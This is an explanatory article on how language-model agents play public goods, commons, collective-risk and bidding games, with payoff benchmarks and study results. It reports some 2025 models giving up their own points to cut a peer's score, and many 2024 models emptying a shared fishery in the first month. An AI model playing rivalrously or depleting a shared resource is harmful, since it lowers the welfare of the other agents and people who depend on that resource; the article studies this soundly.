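# Zero-sum and non-zero-sum play by language-model agents in resource-sharing games

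## Zero-sum play, selfish play and shared resources

In a resource-sharing game, several players contribute to a common pot or draw on a common stock. Each player can usually gain by giving less or taking more, but the group ends up poorer if everyone does so. Economists have run these games in laboratories with paid volunteers for decades, mostly to find out when people cooperate. Since 2023, researchers have also had language models play them, partly as stand-ins for people and partly to see how AI agents treat one another when they depend on the same resource.

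The standard example is the public goods game, in which contributions to a pot grow by some factor and everyone shares the pot equally, regardless of what they contributed. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used a version with four players who receive 20 tokens each. The players decide privately and simultaneously how many tokens to contribute, keeping the rest. Each player then gets 0.4 tokens for every token in the pot, so a player who contributes one token gets back only 0.4, while the group as a whole gets 1.6.

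| What the four players do | Each contributor ends with | Each non-contributor ends with | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contribute 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three contribute 20, one keeps everything | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| One contributes 20, three keep everything | 8 | 28 | 92 |
| All keep everything | – | 20 | 80 |

The total ranges from 80 to 128 depending on what the players do, so this is a non-zero-sum game, in which all players can gain or lose together. In a zero-sum game, one side's gain always equals the others' loss. The example would be zero-sum if the return per token were 0.25 instead of 0.4, because the pot would then only redistribute tokens and the total would stay at 80 whatever the players did.

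The player with 44 tokens is free-riding, which means benefiting from the others' contributions while giving nothing. If all four keep everything, they are in a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing only their own choice. A player who contributed 20 instead would drop from 20 tokens to 8. The top row shows the welfare optimum, the outcome with the highest total payoff for the group.

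In a common-pool resource game, players withdraw from a shared stock, such as a fishery or a pasture, instead of contributing to one. Anyone in the group can draw on the stock, and each withdrawal leaves less for the rest. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, a simulation for language models in which five agents fish a lake whose stock doubles every month, up to a limit of 100 tons. They can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, but if they take more, the stock shrinks. Even a purely selfish player has a reason to hold back, because the fish it leaves behind are partly its own future catch. In a third type of game, the collective-risk dilemma, a group that misses a savings target may lose everything its members kept.

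Around 1980, Marwell and Ames had human subjects divide tokens between a private exchange with a fixed return and a group exchange. In 1992, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner published experiments on a repeated common-pool game. *Game Theory Meets Large Language Models* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists two 2023 studies among the early language-model versions, Horton's use of models in place of human subjects and the two-player games of Akata and colleagues. GovSim added a commons game in 2024.

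### The game, the goal and the play

People attach the word "zero-sum" to a game, to a goal and to a way of playing, and these can come apart.

A game's structure is its rules and payoffs. The rules determine what each player can do, what each learns about the others and when the game ends. The payoffs are what each player receives for every combination of choices. The four-player game above is non-zero-sum regardless of who plays it or what they believe about it. The experimenter can change the framing, meaning the wording and story used to present the game, without changing the structure.

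The instructions set each player's goal. In *Public goods game*, a classroom version of the same round, Giamattei and Llavador (2020) tell students that their reward depends only on their own total income. In one variant of GovSim, Piatti and colleagues told a newcomer to maximise its own profit and be indifferent to the welfare of the others, but they wrote their baseline instructions to avoid priming the models for cooperation or greed. An experimenter could also tell each player to finish with more tokens than anyone else. The payoffs in tokens would stay the same, but the contest for rank would be zero-sum, since a player can move up a place only if another moves down. A model that keeps all its tokens under that instruction is doing what the prompt asked, so its choice is little evidence of how it would play without the instruction.

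Researchers sometimes try to infer an agent's motive from its moves. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), for instance, treats each agent as if it maximised a sum of three terms: its own payoff, its estimate of the others' payoffs, and a penalty for actions that lie far apart. One parameter sets how heavily the others' payoffs count. At a value of one, the agent in effect maximises the group's total payoff. At zero it would be selfish, and a negative value would describe an agent that gives up some of its own payoff to reduce the others'. The formula describes behaviour and need not correspond to anything inside the model. The parameter may also change from round to round, which lets the formula fit many kinds of play and makes a good fit less informative.

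### Selfish and rivalrous play

A selfish player chooses whatever gives it the most, regardless of what the others get. A rivalrous player tries to finish ahead of the others even if that leaves it with less, which is zero-sum behaviour in the strict sense. In the four-player game an observer cannot tell the two apart, because both do best by keeping all their tokens. Keeping a token rather than contributing it leaves a player 0.6 tokens richer. It also puts that player one full token further ahead of everyone else, because all four draw the same amount from the pot.

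Saijo and Nakamura (1995), in *The "Spite" Dilemma in Voluntary Contribution Mechanism Experiments*, separated selfish play from zero-sum play by raising the return on contributions. Once a contributed token returns more than one token to its contributor, keeping it is a dominated action, meaning that another action earns the player more whatever the others do. A selfish player then contributes everything, but a player who wants to win should still contribute nothing, because players' earnings differ only by the tokens they keep.

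Saijo, Shen and colleagues (2007), in *The Spite Dilemma Revisited*, repeated the experiment in Shanghai with groups of seven. Each player had 10 units, and each unit contributed returned 1/0.7, or about 1.43, to every player. If all seven contribute everything, each earns 100. A player who keeps all 10 units while the rest contribute everything earns about 95.7, and the others earn about 85.7, so that player gives up 4.3 to finish 10 ahead.

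Some people hold back in this situation. Saijo and Nakamura's Japanese subjects fell short of full contribution at the high return by at least as much as they exceeded zero contribution at the low return. The 56 Shanghai students came closer to full contribution. Statistical tests put their mean contribution below 9.3 out of 10 units in one order of play and below 7.7 in the other, compared with upper bounds of 7.7 and 6.1 for the Japanese students. Saijo and colleagues also mention a Canadian replication that found no spite. The result therefore depends on who is playing, and a player who keeps a token may want to win or may have made a mistake. Kumakawa, Saijo and Yamato face the opposite problem in *Isolating and identifying motivations*, where people who contribute more than selfishness predicts may do so because of cooperation, altruism or decision errors.

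Overuse of a commons is just as ambiguous. Suppose an agent takes 20 tons of fish from a lake when 10 would be sustainable. It may have miscalculated how fast the fish regrow, in which case it is not usefully described as selfish or rivalrous. It may expect the others to empty the lake anyway, so that it would lose any fish it left. The prompt may have told it to maximise profit, or it may give no weight to later months. It treats the game as zero-sum only if it is trying to get ahead of the other agents. Rivalry is a real possibility, and Saijo and colleagues cite an experiment that attributed over-exploitation of a commons to attempts to maximise rank. For the models of 2024, however, Piatti and colleagues mainly blame a failure to work out the long-term effects of greedy actions.

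Few experiments with language models separate the two motives. Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025) tried to in *neuralFOMO*, using GPT-5-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Small 3.2, Grok 3 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen 3 model. By late 2026, none of the eight was among the strongest available. Each model chose from four options that gave points to itself and to a peer. It could revise its choice after learning whether it was ahead or behind, and again after seeing the peer's supposed move.

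In one menu, option A gave the model 5 points and the peer 7, while option B gave them 4 and 2. A selfish player would take A. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 took B on every turn, which lowered their own score by one point and the peer's by five, and put them two points ahead instead of two behind. In a printed example, Claude justified B as a positive-sum outcome with a modest edge. Llama 4 Maverick went further in another menu, switching to options where it gave up points to penalise the peer. In one transcript, a Qwen model gave up four points to lower the score of a peer that had just made an aggressive move.

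These choices fit the definition of rivalrous play, though the paper's labels for them are questionable. Mistral Small 3.2 also picked B reliably, but the paper classes it as cooperative because it cited fairness, and classes Claude's identical choice as competitive positioning. The "self-first" score is zero when a model takes the most points on offer and rises as it takes fewer, so a high value actually indicates sacrifice. There was no live opponent. The instructions presented the exercise as a 100-point evaluation, and later turns told the model who was leading, so the prompt itself introduced a competitive goal. The evidence is enough to show that some 2025 models would give up points for a lead under these conditions, but a menu of four options cannot establish how often they would do so in an ordinary resource game.

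### How a language model becomes a player

A language model on its own only turns text into more text. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a model plus a "harness", the code that builds the model's prompts, processes its answers and keeps track of the current state. In a game, the harness does the experimenter's job by sending every player the rules, collecting the replies, converting each reply into a legal move, calculating the payoffs and putting the results into the next prompt.

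Prompts differ a good deal in length and in what they tell the model. The prompt in *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) is a few lines long. It describes a sum of money, a multiplier and an equal split among four participants, then asks for a single whole number. The prompt in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) is longer. It forbids communication, mentions many rounds with the same group, and asks for a number from 0 to 20 with a reason of at most 12 words. It also states that everyone ends up better off when contributions are high than when everyone keeps their tokens. That is true of the game, but it tells the model what the welfare optimum is, so a generous contribution is weaker evidence that the model would have found the optimum unaided.

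The reply format also matters. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), three agents answer in words and the harness sorts each answer into Contribute or Keep, so a player cannot make a partial contribution. Where the prompt asks for a bare number, an ordinary model may have no room to calculate first, but a reasoning model, trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, can still work through the payoffs.

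The model also retains nothing between calls. Its memory of earlier rounds is text that the harness resends, and the experimenter decides what that text includes. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* appends all choices and payoffs to a running history and announces that there will be ten rounds. *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026) used groups of ten agents running on GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-V3. Across sessions, it varied whether the ending was certain or uncertain and whether contributions were public or anonymous.

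That last study also shows how much public goods games can differ. Its agents begin with 10 tokens, the pot triples, and wealth carries over from round toround. After ten rounds, each of the ten agents would own 590,490 tokens if they all always contributed everything, but still only 10 if they all kept everything. In Fehr and Gächter's game, full contribution earns a player 1.6 times what universal keeping does. Contribution rates from the two games are therefore not directly comparable.

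Some designs let the players talk. GovSim's agents choose their catches privately and simultaneously, see what everyone took, and then discuss it in ordinary language. Messages can also pass indirectly. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) has two players with 100 dollars each play for five rounds, and in its printed example the harness passes on the other player's reasons as well as its contribution. In that example, Llama 3.3 70B put in 50 dollars and Gemma 3 12B put in 20. With a multiplier of 1.3, this leaves Gemma with 125.50 dollars and Llama with 95.50, less than it started with. Gemma's reply identified the exercise as a public goods game, which raises a common concern that models trained on textbook accounts of a game may be repeating the expected answer.

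Llama and Gemma formed a mixed group. In self-play, copies of the same model fill every seat. This makes it easier to attribute the outcome to one model, but identical copies with identical prompts tend to act alike. The group can therefore look harmonious only because its members are the same, and a model that cooperates readily never meets one that exploits it. In a mixed group, a model's result depends heavily on its partners, so a high score in one setting is a poor guide to its score in the other.

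### What researchers measure

The basic measure in a public goods game is how much each player contributes, usually as a share of what they could have given. People's contributions tend to fall over time. In Fehr and Gächter's groups without punishment, between 53 and 75 per cent of subjects gave nothing in the final round. The amount given does not reveal a player's motive, and the obvious guess can be wrong whether the contribution is high or low. In *Non-excludable Public Goods Experiments*, Cason, Saijo and colleagues found that free-riding declined as the experiment went on, and they attributed the decline to spite rather than kindness. Players may also misunderstand the game. Giamattei and Llavador give students six practice incomes to calculate before they play. Piatti and colleagues tested their models separately on the simulation's arithmetic, which helps to show whether a harvest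 reflects greed or confusion.

The main measure for a commons is often the survival rate, the share of runs in which the resource is never exhausted. In GovSim, a run lasts 12 months and the resource collapses when fewer than 5 units remain. The survival rate treats a collapse in month 11 the same as one in month 1, so Piatti and colleagues also report the average survival time. With five runs of a scenario, the survival rate can change only in steps of 20 percentage points. A lake can also survive because the agents hardly fish it. Detecting this requires the total payoff or the efficiency, which compares the total catch with the 50 tons a month, or 600 over the full run, that the lake could have yielded.

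The total payoff doesn't show how the tokens were divided. Three contributors and one free-rider produce 116 tokens out of a possible 128, but the free-rider ends up with almost twice as much as anyone else. Researchers therefore also measure the gaps between players, often with the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. Four players who all keep their 20 tokens also finish equal, so equal payoffs don't show that players cooperated. A wide gap doesn't prove rivalry either, because the free-rider finishes 20 tokens ahead whether it was trying to beat the others or only to get more tokens. To identify rivalrous play, an experiment has to let a player give up some of its own payoff to improve its position relative to the others, and record whether it does.

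## What the payoffs make rational

A player gives up payoff only if another choice would have earned it more, so an experiment's results are hard to interpret without a benchmark calculated from the payoffs. The benchmarks below assume that a player knows the rules, calculates correctly and tries to maximize its average payoff, regardless of risk.

### Contributing to a pot

In Fehr and Gächter's public goods game, a player who contributes x of its 20 tokens ends the round with

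20 − x + 0.4 × (everyone's contributions added together).

A player therefore loses 0.6 on each token contributed, whatever the others do. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* gives the general rule that a selfish player contributes nothing if the return per token is below 1, and the group does best with full contribution if the return times the number of players is above 1. With four players, self-interest and the group's interest conflict at any return between 0.25 and 1. Group size does not change the selfish choice, which is to contribute zero in that experiment's groups of 10 and 100.

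*Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* used the four-player numbers with 182 German volunteers, and Teo (2026) used the same numbers with Qwen 2.5 models in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*.

Contributing a token lowers a player's own payoff by 0.6 and raises the other three players' combined payoff by 1.2. A player will therefore contribute everything if it values the others' payoffs more than half as much as its own. This threshold is a weight of 0.5 in the formula from *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, so full contribution doesn't show that a model values the others' payoffs as much as its own.

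Raising the return to 1.2, with nothing else changed, turns the same game into Saijo and Nakamura's test for rivalry.

| What the four players do | Payoffs at a return of 0.4 | Payoffs at a return of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All contribute 20 | 32 each | 96 each |
| Three contribute 20, one keeps everything | 44 for the keeper, 24 for the others | 92 for the keeper, 72 for the others |
| All keep everything | 20 each | 20 each |

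Each contributed token now earns its owner a profit of 0.2 tokens, so a selfish player contributes all 20. A rivalrous player still contributes nothing, because withholding when the others contribute everything lowers its own payoff by only 4 tokens and puts it 20 ahead of each of them.

Even mild rivalry can lead a player to withhold. At a return of 1.2, a player who keeps a token loses 0.2 and takes 1.2 from each of the others, so it will withhold if lowering their average payoff by one token is worth more than a sixth of a token to it. That threshold rises to two thirds of a token at a return of 3, and it was 0.3 in the Shanghai experiment, where the return was 1/0.7. The game can therefore detect mild rivalry when the return is just above 1, but only strong rivalry when the return is high.

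Running both versions with the same model is more informative than running either alone. A selfish player raises its contribution from zero to 20 when the return rises above 1. A rivalrous player contributes zero in both versions, and a player with enough concern for the others contributes 20 in both. A model that contributes out of habit, without looking at the return, also stays at 20, so distinguishing habit from concern requires a further check.

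### Harvesting a stock that regrows

The first benchmark for a fishery is the largest harvest from which the stock can recover by the following month, which Piatti and colleagues call the sustainability threshold. If the lake holds h tons and the remaining fish multiply by g, the threshold is the largest harvest x for which g × (h − x) ≥ h. In GovSim the stock doubles, so the threshold is half of the fish in the lake, or 50 tons when the lake is full.

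Fifty tons is also the most the lake can supply every month. If the agents leave more than 50 tons, some of the regrowth is wasted, because the lake holds no more than 100. If they leave less, next month's stock is smaller. Over 12 months, each agent's share of the steady harvest is 120 tons.

The threshold is a weaker standard once the fish stock has shrunk, because harvesting at the threshold only maintains the current stock. If the lake holds 80 tons, harvesting 40 returns it to 80 after a month, and the agents would have to cut back to 30 to bring it to 100. A group that overfished the lake down to 40 tons and then harvested exactly at the threshold would catch 20 tons a month indefinitely. Harvesting at that rate would not count as overfishing, but the group would catch less than half of what a full lake could supply.

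A selfish agent's best choice depends on what its neighbours do. Suppose the other four always take 10 tons each per month. If the fifth takes 15, the lake grows back only to 90, and the fifth has to take nothing the next month to restore it, so it gains 5 tons and then loses 10. With these neighbours, a selfish agent has no reason to overfish until the last month.

Suppose instead that after one fisher takes an extra 5 tons, all five always take equal shares of half the stock. The stock then stays at 90 tons, and everyone's monthly catch drops from 10 tons to 9. The overfisher breaks even after five months, and the other four bear four fifths of the continuing loss.

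Agents have the least reason to hold back when everyone expects the lake to be empty by the end of next month. A ton left in the water becomes two tons, but the agent that left it can count on only a fifth of them, or 0.4 tons, so a selfish agent takes the fish now. The return is the same as in the four-player public goods game. If the other four agents are about to ask for everything, one agent can't save the lake by holding back. Emptying it at once is therefore a Nash equilibrium, in which each agent gets 20 tons.

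An agent that empties a full lake while its neighbours take 10 tons each gets 60 tons and finishes 50 ahead of each of them, but it could have had 120 tons over the year. Whether it knowingly gave up a larger catch for a lead depends on what it expected the others to do.

### Paying to avoid a shared loss

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tests language models in a collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each and choose in each of ten rounds whether to contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they didn't contribute. If it falls short, a catastrophe destroys all their savings with probability p, which the players know.

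For the group, only two outcomes are worth considering, because contributions to a pool that falls short of 120 units are wasted, and so is anything above 120. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 40 units with probability 1 − p. If the pool reaches exactly 120, the players keep 120 of their 240 units, an average of 20 each. The two outcomes are equally good when 40 × (1 − p) equals 20, which happens when the risk p is one half.

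The harder question is whether individual players would stick to the target. Huynh and colleagues take the possible totals in turn, for any risk below 1:

- If the pool falls short, anyone who paid something would have done better to pay nothing. The only equilibrium that misses the target is the one in which nobody pays.
- If the pool exceeds 120, it does so by at least 2, because all payments are even. Some player could have paid 2 less without causing a shortfall.
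- If the pool is exactly 120, any cut causes a shortfall, so a player who cuts at all should cut to zero. That would be worth 40 × (1 − p) on average, compared with 40 minus its payment if it stays. It stays only if its payment is no more than 40p.

Summed over the six players, the last condition limits the pool to 240p, so the pool can reach 120 only if the risk p is at least one half. If it is, each player paying 20 satisfies the condition and is an equilibrium.

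| Risk of catastrophe | Average payoff if nobody pays | Payoff if everyone pays 20 | Most that one player would pay to complete the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 36 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 28 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.7 | 12 | 20 | 28 |
| 0.9 | 4 | 20 | 36 |

When the risk is high, self-interested players can reach the target, but they won't necessarily do so. Contributing nothing remains an equilibrium even at a risk of 0.9, because a single player can contribute at most 40 units and can't reach the target if nobody else contributes. Self-interested players also need not contribute equally. At 0.9, three players could contribute 36 units each and the other three 4 each. The first three would end with 4 units each and the others with 36, yet no player would gain by changing only their own contribution. The fair share of 20 units is an obvious choice, but it isn't the only one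 the payoffs make rational.

Within any one group, the player who pays least earns most. All six players face the same pool and the same lottery, so their earnings can differ only through their own payments. If the group reaches the target, a player who paid 10 units less than another finishes 10 units ahead. If it misses, the expected lead shrinks to 10 × (1 − p), where p is the probability of catastrophe, and is still positive unless p = 1. A ranking within the group therefore rewards low payments even when they leave everyone worse off. For example, if p is 0.9 and five players each pay 20, the sixth can also pay 20 and keep 20, or pay nothing and expect 4 units while the others expect 2 each.

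Contributing nothing in that position looks rivalrous, since the player gives up 16 units for an expected lead of 2. This inference is less secure than in the public goods game with a return of 1.2, where contributing was best whatever the others did. In this game, a selfish player who expects somebody else to fall short should also withhold, so an experimenter has to know what the player expected to distinguish rivalry from self-interest.

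Scripted partners remove much of that doubt because the best reply to them can be computed. If five partners always pay 2, they contribute 100 units in total, and the sixth player should add the missing 20 if the risk is above one half. If the five always pay 4, they contribute 200, so the sixth should pay nothing. The sixth should also pay nothing if the other five never pay.

Some payments are wasteful whatever a player expects the others to do. At zero risk there is no catastrophe to prevent, so paying only destroys money. Paying is also wasteful once the result is settled. For example, six players can add at most 24 units in the last round, so a pool below 96 before that round can't reach 120. Neither caution nor concern for the group can justify a payment in these cases. Huynh and colleagues use them to detect habit, after finding that most of their five models paid about the same amount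 at every positive risk.

### Bidding for a share of capacity

In the Kelly mechanism, players bid for a resource such as network capacity, each receives a share proportional to its bid, and each pays what it bid. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* uses a version in which two players share one unit of capacity that both value at 2. A player's payoff is

2 × (own bid ÷ total bids) − own bid.

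Equal bids split the capacity in half, giving each player a share worth 1, so both players earn more when their equal bids are lower. Each earns 0.5 when both bid 0.5, and 0.9 when both bid 0.1. But when both bid 0.1, either player can gain by bidding more. A slightly higher bid raises the value of a player's share at a rate of 2 × (the other's bid) ÷ (total bids)², and it costs 1 per unit bid. When both bid 0.1, the rate is 5, well above the cost. The best reply to 0.1 is a bid of about 0.35, which earns 1.21 and leaves the other player with 0.35. When both bid 0.5, the rate equals the cost, so neither player can gain by changing their bid, and this is the Nash equilibrium.

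A rivalrous pair would bid higher still. When the two bids add up to less than 2, the higher bidder finishes ahead, so each wants to outbid the other. The bidding stops when both bid 1 and earn nothing. The game has an advantage over the ordinary public goods game because its bids distinguish three kinds of play: near 0 for cooperative, 0.5 for selfish and 1 for rivalrous. The Gemini Pro agents in the experiment did move towards low bids, but their prompt recommended low bids.

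Whether low bids are cooperative also depends on who counts as a player. When both bidders go from 0.5 to 0.1, together they gain 0.8 and the operator that collects the bids loses 0.8, while the total value of the capacity stays at 2. The game is non-zero-sum for the two bidders but zero-sum once the operator is included, and a regulator might well call the low bids collusion. The paper cites a result that selfish bidding can waste up to a quarter of the efficient value. That bound applies to the capacity's value to its users before they pay, and with two identical users none of that value is lost.

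### What repetition changes

A player who expects to meet the same partners again risks losing their future cooperation by exploiting them. Suppose the four players in the public goods game (at a return of 0.4) each contribute 20 tokens every round, and all intend to stop contributing for good if anyone keeps a token. After each round, the game continues with probability d.

A player who always contributes gets 32 tokens a round. A player who cheats gets 44 once and 20 in every later round. Cheating thus gains 12 tokens now and costs 12 in each round that follows, and the expected number of later rounds is d ÷ (1 − d). The gain and the loss are equal at d = 1/2, when players can expect exactly one more round. In general, the threat works if d is at least

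(cheating payoff − cooperative payoff) ÷ (cheating payoff − payoff after the breakdown).

For this game, that is (44 − 32) ÷ (44 − 20), or one half. The same formula applies to the fishery and the bidding game.

| Game | Cooperative payoff per round | Best payoff from cheating once | Payoff per round after the breakdown | Chance of another round needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, return 0.4 | 32 | 44 | 20 | 0.50 |
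| Fishery, full lake | 10 | 60 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Bidding, low bids of 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.21 | 0.5 | 0.43 |

Restraint is rational in the fishery only over a longer horizon than in the other games, because one agent can take so much at once. But agents don't need to threaten to punish overfishing, since everyone automatically loses when the lake is empty.

In a public goods game, the threat to stop contributing for good is believable because nobody gains by resuming contributions alone once the rest have stopped. Other punishments leave the punisher worse off. Roemer (2019), in *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism*, points out that somebody must then be ready to punish those who fail to punish, which he considers too complicated to explain most human cooperation. However, with the threat to stop for good, a single mistake ends cooperation permanently.

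Repeating the game deters cheating only by players who care about the tokens they would lose when cooperation breaks down. A purely rivalrous player who cheats once gains a 20-token lead over the others and keeps it, because all four earn the same after the breakdown, so the prospect of a breakdown doesn't deter it. Sustained cooperation in a long game is therefore some evidence against strong rivalry, but a patient selfish player would also cooperate.

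All of this depends on the players not knowing which round is the last. Suppose they know there will be ten rounds. In round ten, a selfish player keeps everything because there are no later rounds to affect. In round nine, the players know that nothing they do will lead to cooperation in round ten, so they keep everything then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Game theorists call this backward induction and say that cooperation unravels. Each player then earns 200 tokens over the ten rounds instead of 320.

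Cooperation in the fishery fails in the same way if everyone knows that month 12 is the last. The agents will empty the lake in month 12, so each ton left behind in month 11 is worth only 0.4 tons to the agent that leaves it. They therefore empty the lake in month 11 instead, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to the first. Each agent ends with 20 tons instead of 120.

Players can still have reason to contribute when they know which round is last. At a return of 1.2, a player gains by contributing in every round, including the last. In the collective-risk dilemma, players know that there are ten rounds, but the catastrophe comes after the final one, so a player whose last payment completes the target has good reason to make it. Huynh and colleagues show that the ten-round game allows the same equilibrium totals as a game in which players choose only once how much to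 pay.

Backward induction also requires each player to follow the argument all the way back and be confident that the others will too. People mostly don't behave like this. Teo notes that they usually start by contributing about half their tokens and cut back only slowly. The Qwen 2.5 models he tested, which date from 2024 and had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters, contributed more when the game had no fixed end than when it had one. But they didn't cut their contributions in the last round, even when the prompt told them it was the last. Teo concludes that they reacted to the type of game without working through the rounds. He also cites Affonso's benchmark of 25 models, in which cooperation did collapse in the last round, so continuing to contribute at the end isn't a fixed trait of language models.

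### Kantian equilibrium

A Nash player asks what is best for it, given what the others do. Roemer proposes that cooperative people instead ask which action they would like everyone to take. If all players have the same options and payoffs, they arrive at the same answer. Roemer calls this a simple Kantian equilibrium, after Kant's rule of acting only on principles one could want everyone to follow.

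The Kantian player need not care about anyone else. It chooses the action that would give it the most if everyone did the same. In the public goods game it contributes everything, because it would get 32 tokens if all did so and 20 if all kept everything. By the same rule, it catches 10 tons a month from the full lake. In the collective-risk dilemma it pays 20 units when the risk is above one half and nothing when it is below. In the bidding game it makes the lowest bid allowed.

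Roemer proves that if each player is always hurt when others take more (or always helped when others contribute more), the result is efficient, meaning that no alternative makes some players better off and none worse off. To see why in a fishery, suppose some other set of catches were at least as good for everyone and better for someone. The player who fishes least under that alternative would be even better off if everybody fished as little as it does, because the others would take less. It would then prefer that common level to the Kantian one, which contradicts the definition of the Kantian level as the common level it likes best.

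*Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents (extended abstract)* (2021) recounts how other writers had reached the same definition by different routes. One is team reasoning, in which a player asks what "we" should do. Another is Douglas Hofstadter's superrationality, in which a player assumes that equally rational players will reach the same conclusion and so considers only outcomes where all act alike.

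That assumption is strange when made about other people but less so about copies of one program, as Bharadwaj, Gujar and Narahari (2026) observe in *Kant-Q*. Their program, which is not a language model, learns by trial and error and updates its estimates only after rounds in which every agent chose the same action. In a simplified GovSim fishery with five agents, each agent settled on taking 10 tons a month from a full lake and caught 120 tons in total. Ordinary self-interested learners each asked for more than 40 tons from a full lake, emptied it in the first month and got 20 tons each.

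The success depended on coordination during training. The Kant-Q agents shared a random seed, so they all tried the same action at the same time. When they explored independently, they seldom chose the same action even though they were copies, and the lake lasted 5.4 months on average. Language models in self-play have a similar problem, since copies that read different histories or sample different replies may not decide alike.

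The main objection is that a Kantian player does badly among players who reason differently. In the four-player game, one Kantian who contributes 20 tokens beside three selfish players ends with 8, while they each get 28. A Kant-Q agent neither detects nor punishes a partner that always defects. Roemer concedes the point for a game that strangers play only once, where he considers the Nash choice rational. His Kantians need trust, which comes from experience or social convention, and many of them may cooperate only if enough others do.

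Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, prove that Kantian players are at a disadvantage against selfish ones in a two-player public good game, then look for a way around it. In their variant of Kantian reasoning, a player asks whether it would want everyone to scale their contributions up or down by the same factor. Suppose each player's payoff is the total contributed minus half the square of its own contribution. Two selfish players contribute 1 unit each and earn 1.5, while two Kantians contribute 2 each and earn 2. When a Kantian meets a selfish player, the selfish player contributes 1 and earns 2.12, while the Kantian contributes about 1.62 and earns 1.31, which is less than it would earn if both were selfish.

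They fix this by scaling only contributions above the selfish level. The selfish player contributes nothing above that level, so scaling leaves its contribution unchanged. The Kantian therefore can't imagine its partner giving more, so it does best to match the selfish contribution, and both earn 1.5. Two Kantians still earn 2. A Kantian then never earns less than it would by being selfish, but the calculation assumes that players can recognise each other's type. A language model facing an unknown partner would first have to learn the partner's type from its moves.

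*Kantian Equilibrium in the Age of Multi-Agent Systems* reports a first experiment with language models, in which agents with Kantian prompts played alongside payoff-maximising ones in a commons game about shared computing resources. The models could reproduce Kantian reasoning, but the results varied with how the prompt described the Kantian agent, and weaker models sometimes appeared more effective.

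In an ordinary public goods game, a Kantian, an altruist and a patient selfish player may all contribute everything. The collective-risk dilemma at zero risk is a better test of why a model contributes. A Kantian and an altruist would both want everyone to contribute nothing in that game, because contributions help nobody. A model that contributes anyway may be following a habit or a cue in the prompt, or it may have misread the game.

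## Experiments in which agents harvest a common resource

A fishery is in theory a fairly easy test, because even a selfish agent does best over a year if the lake stays full of fish and the other agents also limit their catch. Most of the models that Piatti and colleagues tested in GovSim in 2024 emptied the lake in the first month. Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with newer models, another language and different prompts, and in July 2026 a separate group published a similar game about electricity. These experiments show how often groups of agents deplete a shared resource, but they show less clearly why.

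### How GovSim works

The prompt gives each agent a name and a trade. In the fishery scenario, John shares a lake with Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke, can catch between 0 and 100 tons a month, and earns a thousand dollars per ton. In the pasture scenario, five shepherds decide how many flocks to send onto 100 hectares of grass, and each flock eats one hectare. In the pollution scenario, five factory owners share a river, and each pallet of widgets they make pollutes 1 per cent of its water. The grass and the clean water regrow as the fish do, so the sustainable share is 10 units a month per agent in all three scenarios.

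Each month begins with the harvest. If the agents' requests exceed the stock, the simulation hands it out at random, one unit at a time. The agents then meet in a group chat, which a simulated mayor opens by announcing what everyone caught. Afterwards each agent writes down what to remember from the conversation and draws general lessons from its memories. These notes go into its later prompts.

The rules also give each fisherman a goal, which is "to optimize his income in the long run over many months". The agents are therefore supposed to be self-interested but patient, and an agent that depletes the lake in January fails by its own standard as well as the group's.

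### Which groups kept the resource alive

Piatti and colleagues refer to fifteen models but list sixteen, all from 2024 or earlier. Only five of these models ever sustained a resource for the full twelve months.

| Model | Fishery | Pasture | Pollution | Survival rate over 15 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 53.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 46.7% |
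| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.7% |
| The other eleven | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0% |

The eleven models were GPT-3.5, Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet, three sizes of Llama 2, two of Llama 3, Mistral-7B, Mixtral-8x7B and Qwen-72B. Most used up the whole stock in the first month, so each agent harvested an average of 20 units out of the 120 available to it over the year.

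The overall rates average over large differences between scenarios. GPT-4-turbo sustained the fish stock in every fishery run but exhausted the pasture within two months in every pasture run, although the two scenarios used the same numbers. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the fishery is easier because agents have to think only about fish, whereas shepherds have to relate sheep to grass. That may be right for the GPT models, but it doesn't fit Claude 3 Opus, which did better with sheep than with fish and never lasted past the first month in the river scenario.

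Five runs also provide less evidence than five independent runs would. The experimenters set the models to pick the most probable next word each time, so repeated runs can be nearly identical. For example, all five of Llama-3-8B's fishery runs ended with exactly the same inequality score.

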